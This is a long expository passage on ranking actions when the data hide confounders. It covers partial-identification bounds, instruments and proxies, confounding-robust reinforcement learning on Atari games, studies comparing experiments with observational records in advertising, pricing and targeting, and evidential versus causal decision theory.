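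Both rules rank A first here, but they can disagree. Suppose doctors used an old treatment on 90% of patients, with a 50% recovery rate, and a new one on 10%, with a 90% recovery rate. The intervals are 0.45 to 0.55 for the old treatment and 0.09 to 0.99 for the new one. The worst-case rule ranks the old treatment first. The regret rule ranks the new treatment first because its largest regret is 0.46, compared with 0.54 for the old one.

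*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats Manski's objection that the worst-case rule is unreasonably pessimistic. Without further assumptions, the lowest possible success rate for an action a is P(success, a), which is zero if a is untried. The rule therefore ranks actions by how many past successes followed each of them, as success conditioning does, and would choose keyhole surgery for small kidney stones. Someone who knows nothing about why surgeons chose each operation could defend that choice, but it is a mistake if stone size is known to be the only confounder.

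A planner can reduce the largest regret further by splitting the patients between A and B. In the first example, suppose a share d of them receives B. The most the planner could lose is 0.68 × d if A is better and 0.32 × (1 − d) if B is better. Setting d to 0.32 makes these equal and lowers the largest regret to about 0.22. If a lottery decides who gets B, the split is also a randomised experiment, so the planner will soon know more about how A and B compare.

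### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that influences which action someone takes but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a rota assigns patients to two clinicians with different habits. The diagram is

clinician → treatment → recovery

with a hidden factor, such as the severity of the illness, that has arrows to both treatment and recovery. There is no arrow from clinician to recovery, and nothing connects the clinician to severity. The assumption is that each clinician's patients would have had the same average recovery rate under any given treatment.

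The bounds for each clinician must then contain the same true rate, so the analyst can take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, as *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) explains. In an example from Manski, the data from three clinicians give survival rates of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. Only rates from 0.5 to 0.6 fit all three, and the first interval does not affect this result even though it is the narrowest.

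An instrument can settle a ranking that the logs leave open. Suppose the two clinicians saw 100 patients each:

| | Recovered with A | Recovered with B | Limits for A | Limits for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 70 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.04 to 0.94 |
| Second clinician | 26 of 30 | 36 of 70 | 0.26 to 0.96 | 0.36 to 0.66 |
| Both | 96 of 120 | 40 of 80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.66 |

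The totals match the original example, with A given to 60% of patients and recovery rates of 80% and 50%. But now A's lowest possible recovery rate is higher than B's highest, so A is better if we ignore sampling error, which would matter with only 200 patients. The first clinician's records leave a narrow range for A's recovery rate because that clinician nearly always used A. If one clinician always used A and the other always used B, the rota would amount to a randomised trial.

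The assumption fails if the clinicians differ in other ways that affect recovery. The first clinician might be more experienced and give better care after treatment, which would add an arrow from clinician to recovery. If the intervals didn't intersect, we would know the assumption was violated, but it can be violated even when they do.

Many researchers use instruments to get a single number instead of an interval. In the example, 74% of the first clinician's patients recovered and 62% of the second's did. The first clinician used A 60 points more often. Dividing the 12-point difference in recovery by the 60-point difference in use of A gives an effect of 20 points. If no patient would have received A from the second clinician but B from the first, this is the average effect among patients whose treatment depended on which clinician they saw. Supporters of such estimates regard them as a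 major advance in credibility. Manski objects that a planner who must choose one treatment for everyone needs the average effect over everyone. In this example, that average is only known to lie between 4 and 44 points.

### Proxies

Sometimes the records omit a confounder but include rough signs of it. Suppose the kidney-stone records left out stone size but included a reading from a blurry X-ray ("small" or "large") that was right 80% of the time. Adjusting for the reading as though it were the true size gives success rates of about 80% for open surgery and 81% for keyhole surgery. This ranking is still wrong, because patients with the same reading have stones of different sizes.

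A second proxy can remove the rest of the confounding. Suppose the records also say whether the patient's pain was mild or severe, and that pain was severe for 70% of large stones and 30% of small ones. The diagram has these arrows:

- pain ← stone size → X-ray reading
- operation ← stone size → success
- operation → success

Pain may influence the choice of operation. We assume that pain is otherwise linked to success and to the X-ray reading only through stone size, and that the operation doesn't affect the reading.

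The analyst then looks for two numbers, h_small and h_large, one for each X-ray reading. Among patients who had open surgery, their average must match the success rate at each level of pain:

- Mild pain: 0.461 × h_small + 0.539 × h_large = 0.818
- Severe pain: 0.275 × h_small + 0.725 × h_large = 0.755

The weights are the shares of patients with each reading. Before rounding, the solution is h_small = 0.998 and h_large = 0.663. Across all 700 patients, the reading was "small" for 50.6%, so the estimate for open surgery is

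0.506 × 0.998 + 0.494 × 0.663 = 0.833

This is the same figure the back-door formula gave when the true size was known. The same steps for keyhole surgery give 0.779, so the ranking is now correct. The analyst did not need to know how accurate the X-ray or the pain report was.

The method would give wrong results if pain were linked to success other than through stone size. Frail patients, for example, might report more pain and also recover less well, and the method would then count the effects of frailty as effects of stone size. The method also needs informative proxies. If pain were barely related to stone size, the two equations would be almost identical, and small sampling errors would lead to large errors in the results. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2024) extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

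### Learning games from a masked screen

Bounds can also replace ordinary action values in reinforcement learning. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, an expert may hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that learns from the expert's play but can't see the opponent will overrate centre shots. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents Causal-DQN, which is designed for this situation. It adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns action values with a neural network.

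Causal-DQN learns a lower bound on each action value:

lower bound = β(a | s) × m + (1 − β(a | s)) × w

Here m is the average of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state when the demonstrator took action a in state s. The worst case, w, is the lowest possible reward plus the value of the worst next state. This is the lower Manski bound applied at every step.

Li and colleagues tested it on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learners saw a version with some areas masked. They chose the masks by finding what the demonstrator paid attention to, such as the opponent and the scoreboard in Pong. Each learner trained for a million steps, with five runs per game. These are the average scores in four of the games:

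| Game | Demonstrator | DQN learning by its own play | DQN learning from the demonstrator | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the twelve games. The DQN that learned from the same demonstrator averaged 0.10, and the one that learned by playing averaged 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, even though its input showed less of the screen.

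The size of the gap should be interpreted with caution, partly because a million steps is a short training run. Li and colleagues report that the DQN learning by its own play usually began to improve after about three million. Causal-DQN also kept requesting new actions from the demonstrator during training, so it didn't learn from a fixed log. Its formula gives more weight to actions that the demonstrator took often, which is useful when the demonstrator is an expert. The main comparison doesn't include an agent that simply imitates the demonstrator, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from this weighting.

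The theory also assumes that the hidden information is drawn anew at every step. In Pong, the opponent's position carries over from one step to the next, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the game.

### Using doubtful logs to guide live trials

A learner that can act for itself doesn't have to trust the logs' ranking and can use them just to decide what to try first. In a second paper, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), Li, Zhang and Bareinboim do this through reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards for reaching promising states:

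shaped reward = reward + φ(next state) − φ(current state)

The function φ scores how promising a state is. Because the scores enter the reward as differences, they don't change which policy is best, though a poor φ can slow the learner down.

Li and colleagues set φ to an upper bound on the best achievable value of each state. The calculation resembles the one in Causal-DQN, except that they assume the best possible outcome for actions the demonstrator didn't take. With several logs, they use the lowest upper bound for each state.

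One example is a robot walking down a hallway. The true value is 5.5 for being stable and 5.0 for being unstable. Estimates from the logs of a skilled demonstrator, who knew the right step size, are 10 for both. Estimates from an unskilled demonstrator's logs are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so a robot that learned from them would prefer to be unstable. The bounds calculated from both sets of logs are 9.5 for stable and 9.0 for unstable, which are much too high but rank the two states correctly.

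The main tests used four small grid worlds with wind that only the demonstrators could sense. In two, a demonstrator took a risky route past lava but moved only when the air was still, so the route looked safe in the logs, and shaping based on ordinary value estimates slowed the learner down. The third was a maze with three coins, two of which were traps that only an agent able to sense the wind could collect. In all three, shaping with the upper bounds led the learner efficiently to the best policy. In the fourth, an empty grid, the bounds did no better than other kinds of shaping. A learner without shaping did poorly in all four grids, but Li and colleagues expected this, partly because its standard settings didn't suit the rewards.

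### Adding a small experiment to a large log

Randomising the action remains the most direct remedy for hidden confounding, and a log can make the experiment much smaller. For treatment A, the recovery rate is

P(recovery | do(A)) = 0.48 + 0.40 × q

where q is the recovery rate with A among patients whose doctors would have chosen B. The log already supplies the 0.48, so the experiment only has to measure q. (The casino gamblers could work out such a number from two win rates.) Similarly, the rate for B is 0.20 + 0.60 × r, where r is the recovery rate with B among patients whose doctors would have chosen A.

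Suppose a hospital asks doctors what they would prescribe, then picks 100 patients at random from each group and gives them the other treatment. Of those switched to A, 50 recover, and of those switched to B, 90 recover:

- Treatment A: 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68
- Treatment B: 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74

A led by 30 points in the log, but B is better by 6. If the log is large, a rough 95% interval for B's lead runs from 1 to 11 points. An ordinary trial with 100 patients on each treatment would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, too wide to rank the treatments. As before, this result requires the doctors' answers to match the way they prescribed in the log.

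Another approach uses the log to estimate how the effect varies between patients and the experiment to correct the average effect. Suppose a model fitted to a large log predicts that A beats B by 40 points for younger patients and 20 points for older ones, with equal numbers of each. In a small trial, A leads by only 6 points on average, 24 less than the model's average of 30. Subtracting 24 from each prediction gives 16 points for younger patients and −4 for older ones, so older patients should get B. This correction is right only if hidden confounding shifted both predictions by the same amount, and the trial may be too small to check whether it did.

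### What experiments cost and what they miss

An experiment can show that an action is worse only if someone receives that action. Hess and colleagues note that experiments are often infeasible or unethical. Kallus and Zhou add that even randomised trials can be confounded, for example when participants don't follow their assigned treatment or drop out.

A trial's size limits what it can detect. If a treatment causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A large log may be the only evidence on such harms, even if it is confounded.

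A trial also needs a sensible rule for acting on its result. Medical researchers usually keep the existing treatment unless the new one is significantly better. Manski points out that they typically allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10–20% chance of failing to adopt one that is better. The theory behind these tests does not justify that imbalance, and the tests do not account for how much patients lose from each mistake. He recommends choosing the rule that minimises the largest regret instead.

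Finally, a trial's result applies directly only to the people and conditions it studied. Manski notes that randomisation has no inherent advantage for extending a result to a different population. The hormone therapy trial included few younger women, for whom Kallus and Zhou say the treatment could be beneficial. It gave strong evidence about the average effect in the women it enrolled, but much less about whether a doctor should offer the therapy to a woman who had just reached menopause.

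## How often do non-causal predictions rank actions wrongly in practice?

Companies can check estimates made from their records by running trials, but the published comparisons don't establish how often non-causal predictions rank actions wrongly. Most come from advertising and marketing, and they usually report how wrong an estimated effect was, not whether the best action still ranked first. The non-causal ranking was backwards in some cases and did as well as a causal one, or better, in others.

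### Advertisements and the people who would have bought anyway

eBay pays search engines to show its advertisements to people who search for certain words. People who click on such an advertisement often intended to buy already, so the sales that follow clicks overstate what the advertisement achieved. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the effect with a series of large field experiments at eBay. The returns were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. For brand keywords, which are searches that include the company's own name, they found no measurable short-term benefit at all. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine will probably find the site without an advertisement.

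eBay was choosing whether to buy the advertisements. An estimate that attributes the sales to them ranks buying first, but if they add no sales, eBay does better not to buy them, unless they have some long-term benefit.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, made a similar comparison for 663 trials that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial lasted 30 days and involved about 7.3 million users. Each trial had a randomised control group, which gave a reliable estimate of the advertisement's effect. The study then estimated the effect as an advertiser without a control group might, by comparing users in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who happened not to.

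They adjusted for over 5,000 facts about each user, including earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond. One method, propensity matching, compared users with similar estimated chances of seeing the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, combined a propensity model with an outcome model, much as the doubly robust estimator does. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the campaign raised the number of users who took some step:

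| Step | Trial | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose an advertiser needs a 10% lift in purchases to cover the cost of a campaign. If the true lift is 5% but the estimate is 24%, the campaign would look well worth repeating, but the advertiser would lose money each time they ran it.

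These medians don't show whether the methods ranked the campaigns correctly. Overstating every lift fivefold would have left the order unchanged, but the errors were uneven. Both methods were more accurate for campaigns seeking new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, so a ranking that mixed the two would tend to place the second kind too high. For example, if a campaign for new customers had a true lift of 10% and an estimate of 20%, and one for previous customers had a true lift of 8% and an estimate of 30%, the worse campaign would rank first.

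Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an auction that uses constantly changing information about the user. Platforms don't usually store the details of these auctions. Gordon and other co-authors had tried propensity matching on 15 Facebook trials in 2019. The later study had many more trials and much richer information about users, but the errors were still large. Gordon and colleagues also describe a study by Tunuguntla (2021), who had the auction data because he built his own system for bidding on advertisements. His observational estimate matched the result of a trial.

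### Prices and sales records

Shops and lenders often use past sales to predict the revenue at each price, then choose the price with the highest predicted revenue. This method doesn't account for why they charged those prices in the past. Suppose a hotel charges £100 in quiet weeks, when it sells 50 rooms, and £150 in busy weeks, when it sells 80. In its records, weekly revenue is £5,000 at the lower price and £12,000 at the higher one.

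Suppose the hotel has to set one price for the whole year, and half the weeks are busy. At £150 it would sell 30 rooms in a quiet week, and at £100 it would sell 100 in a busy one. The average weekly revenue would be £7,500 at £100 and £8,250 at £150. The records show a gap almost ten times as large, but they rank the prices correctly. If guests were more sensitive to price, £150 might fill only 20 rooms in a quiet week and 60 in a busy one. The records would still show more revenue at £150, £9,000 a week against £5,000, but charging £150 all year would bring in an average of £6,000 a week, compared with £7,500 at £100.

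In *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, Bertsimas and Kallus (2016) study the practice of choosing a price from predictions based on observational data. They note that treating a prediction as the effect of a price is generally wrong, but that a seller only cares how well the chosen price performs. They derive limits on how much a seller can lose by choosing this way, and a statistical test of whether the chosen price could be the best one. Using data on how a lender set interest rates, they find that prediction can work well in practice, though with "some critical limitations".

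### Helping the people most at risk

Many companies, like the mobile-phone company mentioned earlier, try to keep customers by sending a special offer to those most likely to leave. Ascarza tested this approach in 2018 and, according to *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023), found that it worked considerably worse than sending the offer to customers with the largest estimated response to it. Later marketing studies had similar results. One plausible reason is that many of the customers most likely to leave have already made up their minds.

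Athey and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on reminders to American students to renew their application for federal financial aid, which they have to do every year. In 2017 the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 randomly chose half of 25,167 community-college students to receive extra reminders by email and text message. The messages raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. A second trial in 2018 found a larger increase, of 12 percentage points.

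Suppose the university could send the messages to only half of the students. Athey and colleagues used the 2017 trial to estimate how much of the full gain each way of choosing that half would deliver, always testing a rule on students whose data had played no part in fitting it:

| Students who get the messages | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to apply without them | Less than a third |
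| The half with the largest effects, estimated directly | 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated from the chance of applying | 75% (95% interval 67–84%) |

Targeting the students who seemed to need help most worked much worse than choosing students at random. The model used to pick them was trained on the control group, so it gave an unconfounded prediction of what each student would do without the messages. But the effect of the messages is the difference between two interventional predictions, one with the messages and one without, and the rule used only the prediction without them. Students who were unlikely to apply were also hard to persuade. Some had dropped out of college by then, and the messages had a smaller effect on them.

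The opposite rule, starting with the students most likely to apply, did well. It even beat the direct estimates when a large share of students received messages. The university could reasonably have argued for either rule beforehand, and needed a trial to find out which worked better.

The direct estimates, which were noisy, came from a causal forest. This algorithm repeatedly divides students into groups so that the effect differs as much as possible between groups, then averages over 3,000 such divisions. The rule in the last row combines prediction with causal estimation. It takes each student's predicted chance of applying without messages and assumes that the messages multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, which the trial measures. If that factor is 1.35, a 50% chance rises to 57%, a 5% chance only to 6.6%, and a 95% chance only to 96.2%, so the rule ranks students with middling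 chances first.

The intervals for the two causal rules overlap, so the advantage of the mixed rule could be partly luck. The advantage also depends on how the effects vary between students. In simulations where they varied much more, the causal forest did best, and a more flexible mixture that also used the forest's estimates matched it. The messages were cheap and there was no sign that they put anyone off, so a university with no limit on messages would have sent them to everybody.

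### Size, order and cut-off

The rule that favoured likely applicants worked although it didn't estimate an effect. An earlier example showed that inaccurate estimates can still rank policies correctly, and *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) applies the same point to deciding whom to treat. If an offer is profitable whenever it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, a model that predicts a rise of 4 points when the true rise is 1.5 still leads to the right decision.

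Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Learning to Rank by Causal Effects*, separate three things that a score for each person might do:

1. Estimation. The score equals the person's true effect.
2. Ordering. Whenever one person's effect is larger than another's, so is their score.
3. Classification. Some cut-off on the score picks out exactly the people whose effects are large enough to justify treatment.

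A score that estimates treatment effects correctly also ranks people correctly, and a score that ranks people correctly can classify them by whether treatment is worthwhile. The reverse doesn't hold. A score can separate people correctly at one cut-off but rank them wrongly on each side of it, and it will then fail if the cost of treatment changes. A score works for every possible cut-off only if it ranks everyone correctly. If two people are ranked in the wrong order and treatment is worthwhile only for the one with the larger effect, any cut-off low enough to include that person will also include the other.

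The next table shows how confounding can affect the ranking. It gives the true effect of an offer on three groups of customers, in percentage points, and the effects a firm would estimate from its records under three kinds of bias.

| Customers | True effect | Same bias for all | Bias grows with the effect | Bias largest for small effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 6 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Occasional | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
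| Regular | 1 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

If the bias is the same for every group, the estimates still put the groups in the right order. A firm that can afford to treat only one group will correctly choose new customers. But if the offer pays for itself only when its effect exceeds 2 points, a firm relying on the estimates would wrongly send it to regular customers as well. The firm could fix this with a higher cut-off, such as 7 points, if it knew how large the bias was.

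Bias that grows with the effect can improve decisions. The true gap between new and occasional customers is 3 points. If sampling error in that gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, unbiased estimates will put the two groups in the wrong order about 16% of the time. The bias widens the gap to 8 points, so the same sampling error reverses the order less than 1% of the time.

The last column reverses the ranking completely. This could happen if the firm had sent most of its past offers to regular customers who were about to buy anyway.

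Fernández-Loría and Loría give conditions under which a score ranks customers correctly by the effect of an action. A single underlying trait, such as interest in buying a car, must account for everything a customer's recorded features reveal about both the score and the effect. Both must also rise steadily with that trait. If these conditions hold, the firm could rank people without measuring the trait, using their chance of buying, the effect of an advertisement on appointments with a dealer, or some other substitute. Advertisers have a strong reason to want such substitutes, because often no more than one in a million people who see an advertisement buy the product.

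Even the frequency of past treatment can serve as a score. Suppose half of the customers gain 10 from an offer and half lose 10, and past managers sent it to 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Repeating the managers' choices would gain an average of 1 per customer, while sending the offer only to the group that received it more often would gain 5. This works only if the managers chose better than at random, and the firm needs other evidence to know whether they did.

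The effect of an action may not rise or fall steadily with a single trait. Students who are more interested in staying at college are more likely to apply for aid, but a reminder has the most effect on those with moderate interest, because the keenest will apply anyway. Ranking students for reminders by their chance of applying therefore ranks the keenest too high.

### Large confounded logs against small experiments

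A firm that could run an experiment may still have far more records from its ordinary business. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, work out when the records lead to better decisions. For a given kind of person, let the margin be the true effect minus the cut-off, and let the shortfall be the true effect minus the average estimate from the confounded records. If the experimental estimates are unbiased and both kinds of estimate vary around their averages in a bell curve, the records are the better guide when

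shortfall / margin < 1 − √(variance from records / variance from experiment)

If the true effect is 6 and the cut-off is 2, the margin is 4. Suppose the records give an estimate of 4 on average, so the shortfall is 2 and the left-hand side is 0.5. They then lead to the right decision more often than the experiment if their variance is less than a quarter of the experiment's, which would usually take more than four times as many cases. If the records give 1 on average, they fall below the cut-off, and more data makes the wrong decision more likely. If they overestimate the effect, the shortfall is negative, and they lead to the right decision more often whenever their variance is no larger than the experiment's.

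They tested this on 7,700 simulated datasets from a 2016 competition, each based on real data about 4,802 people. They added hidden confounding to the observational records, trained causal forests on 4,000 people, and used the forests to decide whom to treat among the remaining 802. The next table shows how often the confounded records led to decisions at least as good as those from an equally large experiment. The shares are calculated from the counts they report.

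| Hidden bias, as a share of the average effect | Records at least as good |
|---|---|
| −100% | 1% |
| −50% | 11% |
| None | 47% |
| +50% | 22% |
| +100% | 20% |

With equal amounts of data, the experiment usually gave better results than the records. The records compared more favourably with smaller experiments, some with as few as 250 people. Overestimating treatment effects did less harm than underestimating them, because most of the treatments helped on average and a forest that overestimates effects tends to favour treatment.

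The test favored the records in one respect, because the added bias was the same for everyone in a dataset, as in the first of the three biased columns above. This bias could push estimates past the cut-off of zero but could not, by itself, make their order differ from that of the true effects. Hidden confounding that varies from person to person could do more damage.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also count the cost of running an experiment. Each participant gets a random treatment when the existing model might have chosen a better one, and the firm recovers that loss only by making better decisions about other people later. Suppose the existing model gains 10 per person, random treatment gains 4, and a model trained on the experiment would gain 10.2. The firm loses 6 on each participant and gains an extra 0.2 on each later customer, so it needs 30 later customers per participant to break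 even. In the simulations with a bias of 50% in either direction, that ratio was typically about 30, even after excluding the datasets where the experiment didn't improve decisions. At that ratio, an experiment on 4,000 people would have to guide decisions about 120,000 others to break even. This calculation leaves out the value of what the firm learns about its own errors, and a firm that reuses a model for years may reach 120,000 quickly.

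Fernández-Loría and Provost's last test used a real trial in which the advertising company Criteo randomly showed or withheld advertisements for nearly 14 million users. On average, the advertisements raised the share of users who visited the advertiser's site by 1.03 percentage points. To create confounding, Fernández-Loría and Provost used the strongest predictor of visits to delete some of the treated users who were least likely to visit and some of the untreated users who were most likely to. They then removed that predictor from the data. The simple difference in visit rates between treated and untreated users rose to 4.08 points, nearly four times the true effect.

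They trained one model on about 6.3 million of these confounded records and another on a clean sample of 50,000 users from the trial. The clean model estimated the average effect much more accurately, but the confounded model was generally better at choosing whom to target, except when the budget covered only a small share of users. A larger experiment would not have paid for itself for an advertiser who wanted to reach 30% of users. The confounded model had over 100 times as much data, and the deletions imitated an advertiser who favours likely visitors. If likely visitors also respond more, as the estimates suggest, this is close to the case in which bias grows with the effect. A different pattern of deletions might have reversed the result.

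### One action for many people, or many actions for one person

All of this evidence on targeting concerns a single action and asks who should get it. The ranking compares one person's effect with another's:

E[R | do(offer), x₁] − E[R | do(no offer), x₁] against E[R | do(offer), x₂] − E[R | do(no offer), x₂]

Someone who has to choose an action for one person makes a different comparison:

E[R | do(a), x] against E[R | do(b), x]

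An error that is the same for every customer doesn't change how customers rank for a given action, but it can change how actions rank for a given customer unless it is also the same for every action. In the earlier table, adding 5 points to the offer's estimated effect on every group left the groups in order. Now suppose the firm could give free delivery instead, with a true effect of 4 points on every group, and estimates that effect correctly. The offer is better than free delivery only for new customers, for whom its true effect is 6 points. But its estimated effects on the three groups are 11, 8 and 6 points, so the firm would choose the offer for everyone.

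The two comparisons also require different information about each person. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) discusses a college that wants to stop students from dropping out. Some students need financial aid because they work too many hours, while others need tutoring because they are behind in mathematics. Mid-term grades may be the best predictor of who will leave, but they don't show which kind of help a student needs.

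A college with 1,600 students can illustrate the model used by Liu, Barocas and colleagues. 400 students have a money problem and 400 have a mathematics problem, including 100 who have both. Students stay only if they have neither problem, so 700 will leave without help. Even a perfect forecast of who will leave gives the college no reason to prefer one kind of help over the other. If the college gives aid to all 700, it keeps the 300 whose only problem was money. If it asks every student about money and gives aid to the 400 with a money problem, it keeps the same 300 and pays for 300 fewer grants, even though the answers predict leaving less well than the perfect forecast. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that, in models of this type with yes-or-no conditions, predicting the outcome is never the most useful thing to measure unless a single action is decisive. They assume that the college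 already knows what each kind of help does, so confounding does not explain why the better forecast is less useful.

### Checks before trusting a non-causal ranking

Some mistakes can be identified without looking at the data. Ranking by a score that predicts only what happens without treatment, like the one for students at risk of not applying, requires a reason to think that the treatment's effect rises or falls with the score. The outcome also has to be the one that matters. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that the customers most likely to buy because of a promotion are not always the ones for whom the promotion is most profitable.

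If there is no experiment to consult, Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest some checks on the records. These rest on a model in which a single hidden factor raises a person's chance of treatment and is also related to their outcome. The confounded estimates then order people correctly if the product of three quantities is positive for everyone:

- how strongly the effect rises with the hidden factor
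- how strongly the untreated outcome rises with it
- the person's propensity minus 0.5

The last item arises because, among people with the same recorded features, those who got treatment have more of the hidden factor than those who didn't. That gap is smallest when the propensity is 50% and widens towards either extreme. (If the factor follows a bell curve, the gap is about 1.6 standard deviations at 50% and 2.5 at 98%.) Suppose people with more of the factor have better outcomes regardless of treatment, and effects grow with the propensity. Above 50%, the bias also grows with the propensity, so it favours the true order. Below 50%, the bias shrinks as the propensity rises, so it works against the true order.

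Nobody can measure the hidden factor, so the checks use the recorded features as a guide:

1. Estimate everyone's propensity. The values should be all above 50% or all below it.
2. See whether people with higher propensities have larger estimated effects, and whether they have better predicted outcomes without treatment. Take the two signs as a guess about the hidden factor.
3. Multiply the signs as above. If the product is negative, don't trust the ranking.
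4. Look for features that contradict the pattern, for example by going with a higher propensity but a smaller estimated effect when the other features go the opposite way.

The Criteo records passed the checks. Propensities ran from 82% to 100%, the correlations in the second check were 0.76 and 0.75, and only one feature broke the pattern, and only weakly. Records from a campaign that had reached a tenth of customers, chosen because they buy more and respond more, would fail. A weakness of the second check is that it takes its effect estimates from the same confounded model it is supposed to test. Fernández-Loría and Provost accept that passing does not guarantee a safe ranking, and treat the checks as a way to spot rankings that are clearly unsafe.

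A firm can also calculate how much bias would make a confounded model unprofitable to use. The Criteo example assumes that an advertisement costs $0.01 and an extra visit is worth $0.49, so an advertisement pays for itself if it raises the chance of a visit by about 2 percentage points. Using the confounded model would be profitable unless bias made up more than 86% of the estimated effects, and it actually made up 65%. The calculation also assumes that the bias is proportional to each person's effect. This guarantees the right ranking, so the calculation tests only the cut-off.

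A randomised trial is a better test than any of these, and it can be much smaller than one meant for training a model. The firm sorts participants by score and compares treated with untreated people near the top of the list, then near the bottom. If the effect isn't larger at the top, the score doesn't rank people by their response, however well it predicts what they will do. The trial still has to be larger than one that measures only the average effect. With 50,000 Criteo users, the standard error was 0.24 points for the average effect and would be roughly twice that for the difference between the top and bottom halves. A trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about a point or more, which is as large as the average effect.

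## Can it be rational to rank actions by what choosing them indicates?

Every method described so far treats what a choice reveals about hidden circumstances as a source of error. Some philosophers think instead that an agent ranking its own options should count whatever each option indicates, even if the option doesn't cause it. The dispute matters in practice because some economists and bloggers want to make decisions with betting markets that rank options in much the same way.

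### Two ways to weigh an outcome

Evidential decision theory goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s. An agent ranks each act A by

V(A) = Σ_o P(o | A) × U(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is how much the agent values each one, and P stands for the agent's own degrees of belief. V(A) measures how glad the agent would be to learn that it was going to do A.

Causal decision theory is a response to cases where good news and good effects come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces several versions. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) replaced P(o | A) with the probability that o would happen if the agent did A. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided such "would" statements. They let K stand for a full description of everything relevant that the act can't affect, and hold its probability fixed:

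U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_o P(o | K, A) × U(o)

This is the back-door formula with K in place of the confounders. Jeffrey's V(A) expands into the same sum but weighted by P(K | A), so the theories differ only over whether an agent should revise its beliefs about K when it supposes it will do A.

### The smoking gene

The best-known test is a fictional world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A gene causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, and no one can test for it. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 carry the gene. Half of the carriers get cancer, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 500 smokers, 325 carry the gene, and of the 500 non-smokers, 175 do. The cancer rates are therefore:

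- Smokers: 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 36%
- Non-smokers: 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 24%

An agent who regards itself as a typical member of this population values smoking at 5 and cancer at −100. On the causal calculation, its chance of carrying the gene is 50% whether or not it smokes, so its chance of cancer stays at 30%.

| | Smoke | Abstain | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 5 − 36 = −31 | −24 | Abstain |
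| Causal | 5 − 30 = −25 | −30 | Smoke |

Most people favor the causal ranking here. Abstaining would be welcome news about the agent's genes, but it can't change them, so the agent would give up a pleasure for nothing.

### Newcomb's problem

Opinion is more divided on a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time for each kind of choice. The evidential values are:

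- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For the causal values, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The choice can't affect p, because the predictor has already acted:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking two boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. The evidential ranking favours taking one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

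Evidentialists point out that people who take one box end up much richer. Causalists reply that the one-boxers were more often given a full box, and that each of them would have had another $1,000 by taking both. If a coin toss unknown to the predictor had settled everyone's choice, both groups would have found the same share of full boxes, and the two-boxers would have ended up $1,000 richer on average. But an evidentialist can answer that the agent is making the kind of choice the predictor is good at predicting, not tossing a coin.

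The argument from riches has another weakness. Weatherson (2024) observes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases where one predictably earns more than the other. He describes a sequence of choices in which evidentialists do worse. Causalists can also agree that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction. They deny only that taking one box is rational afterwards.

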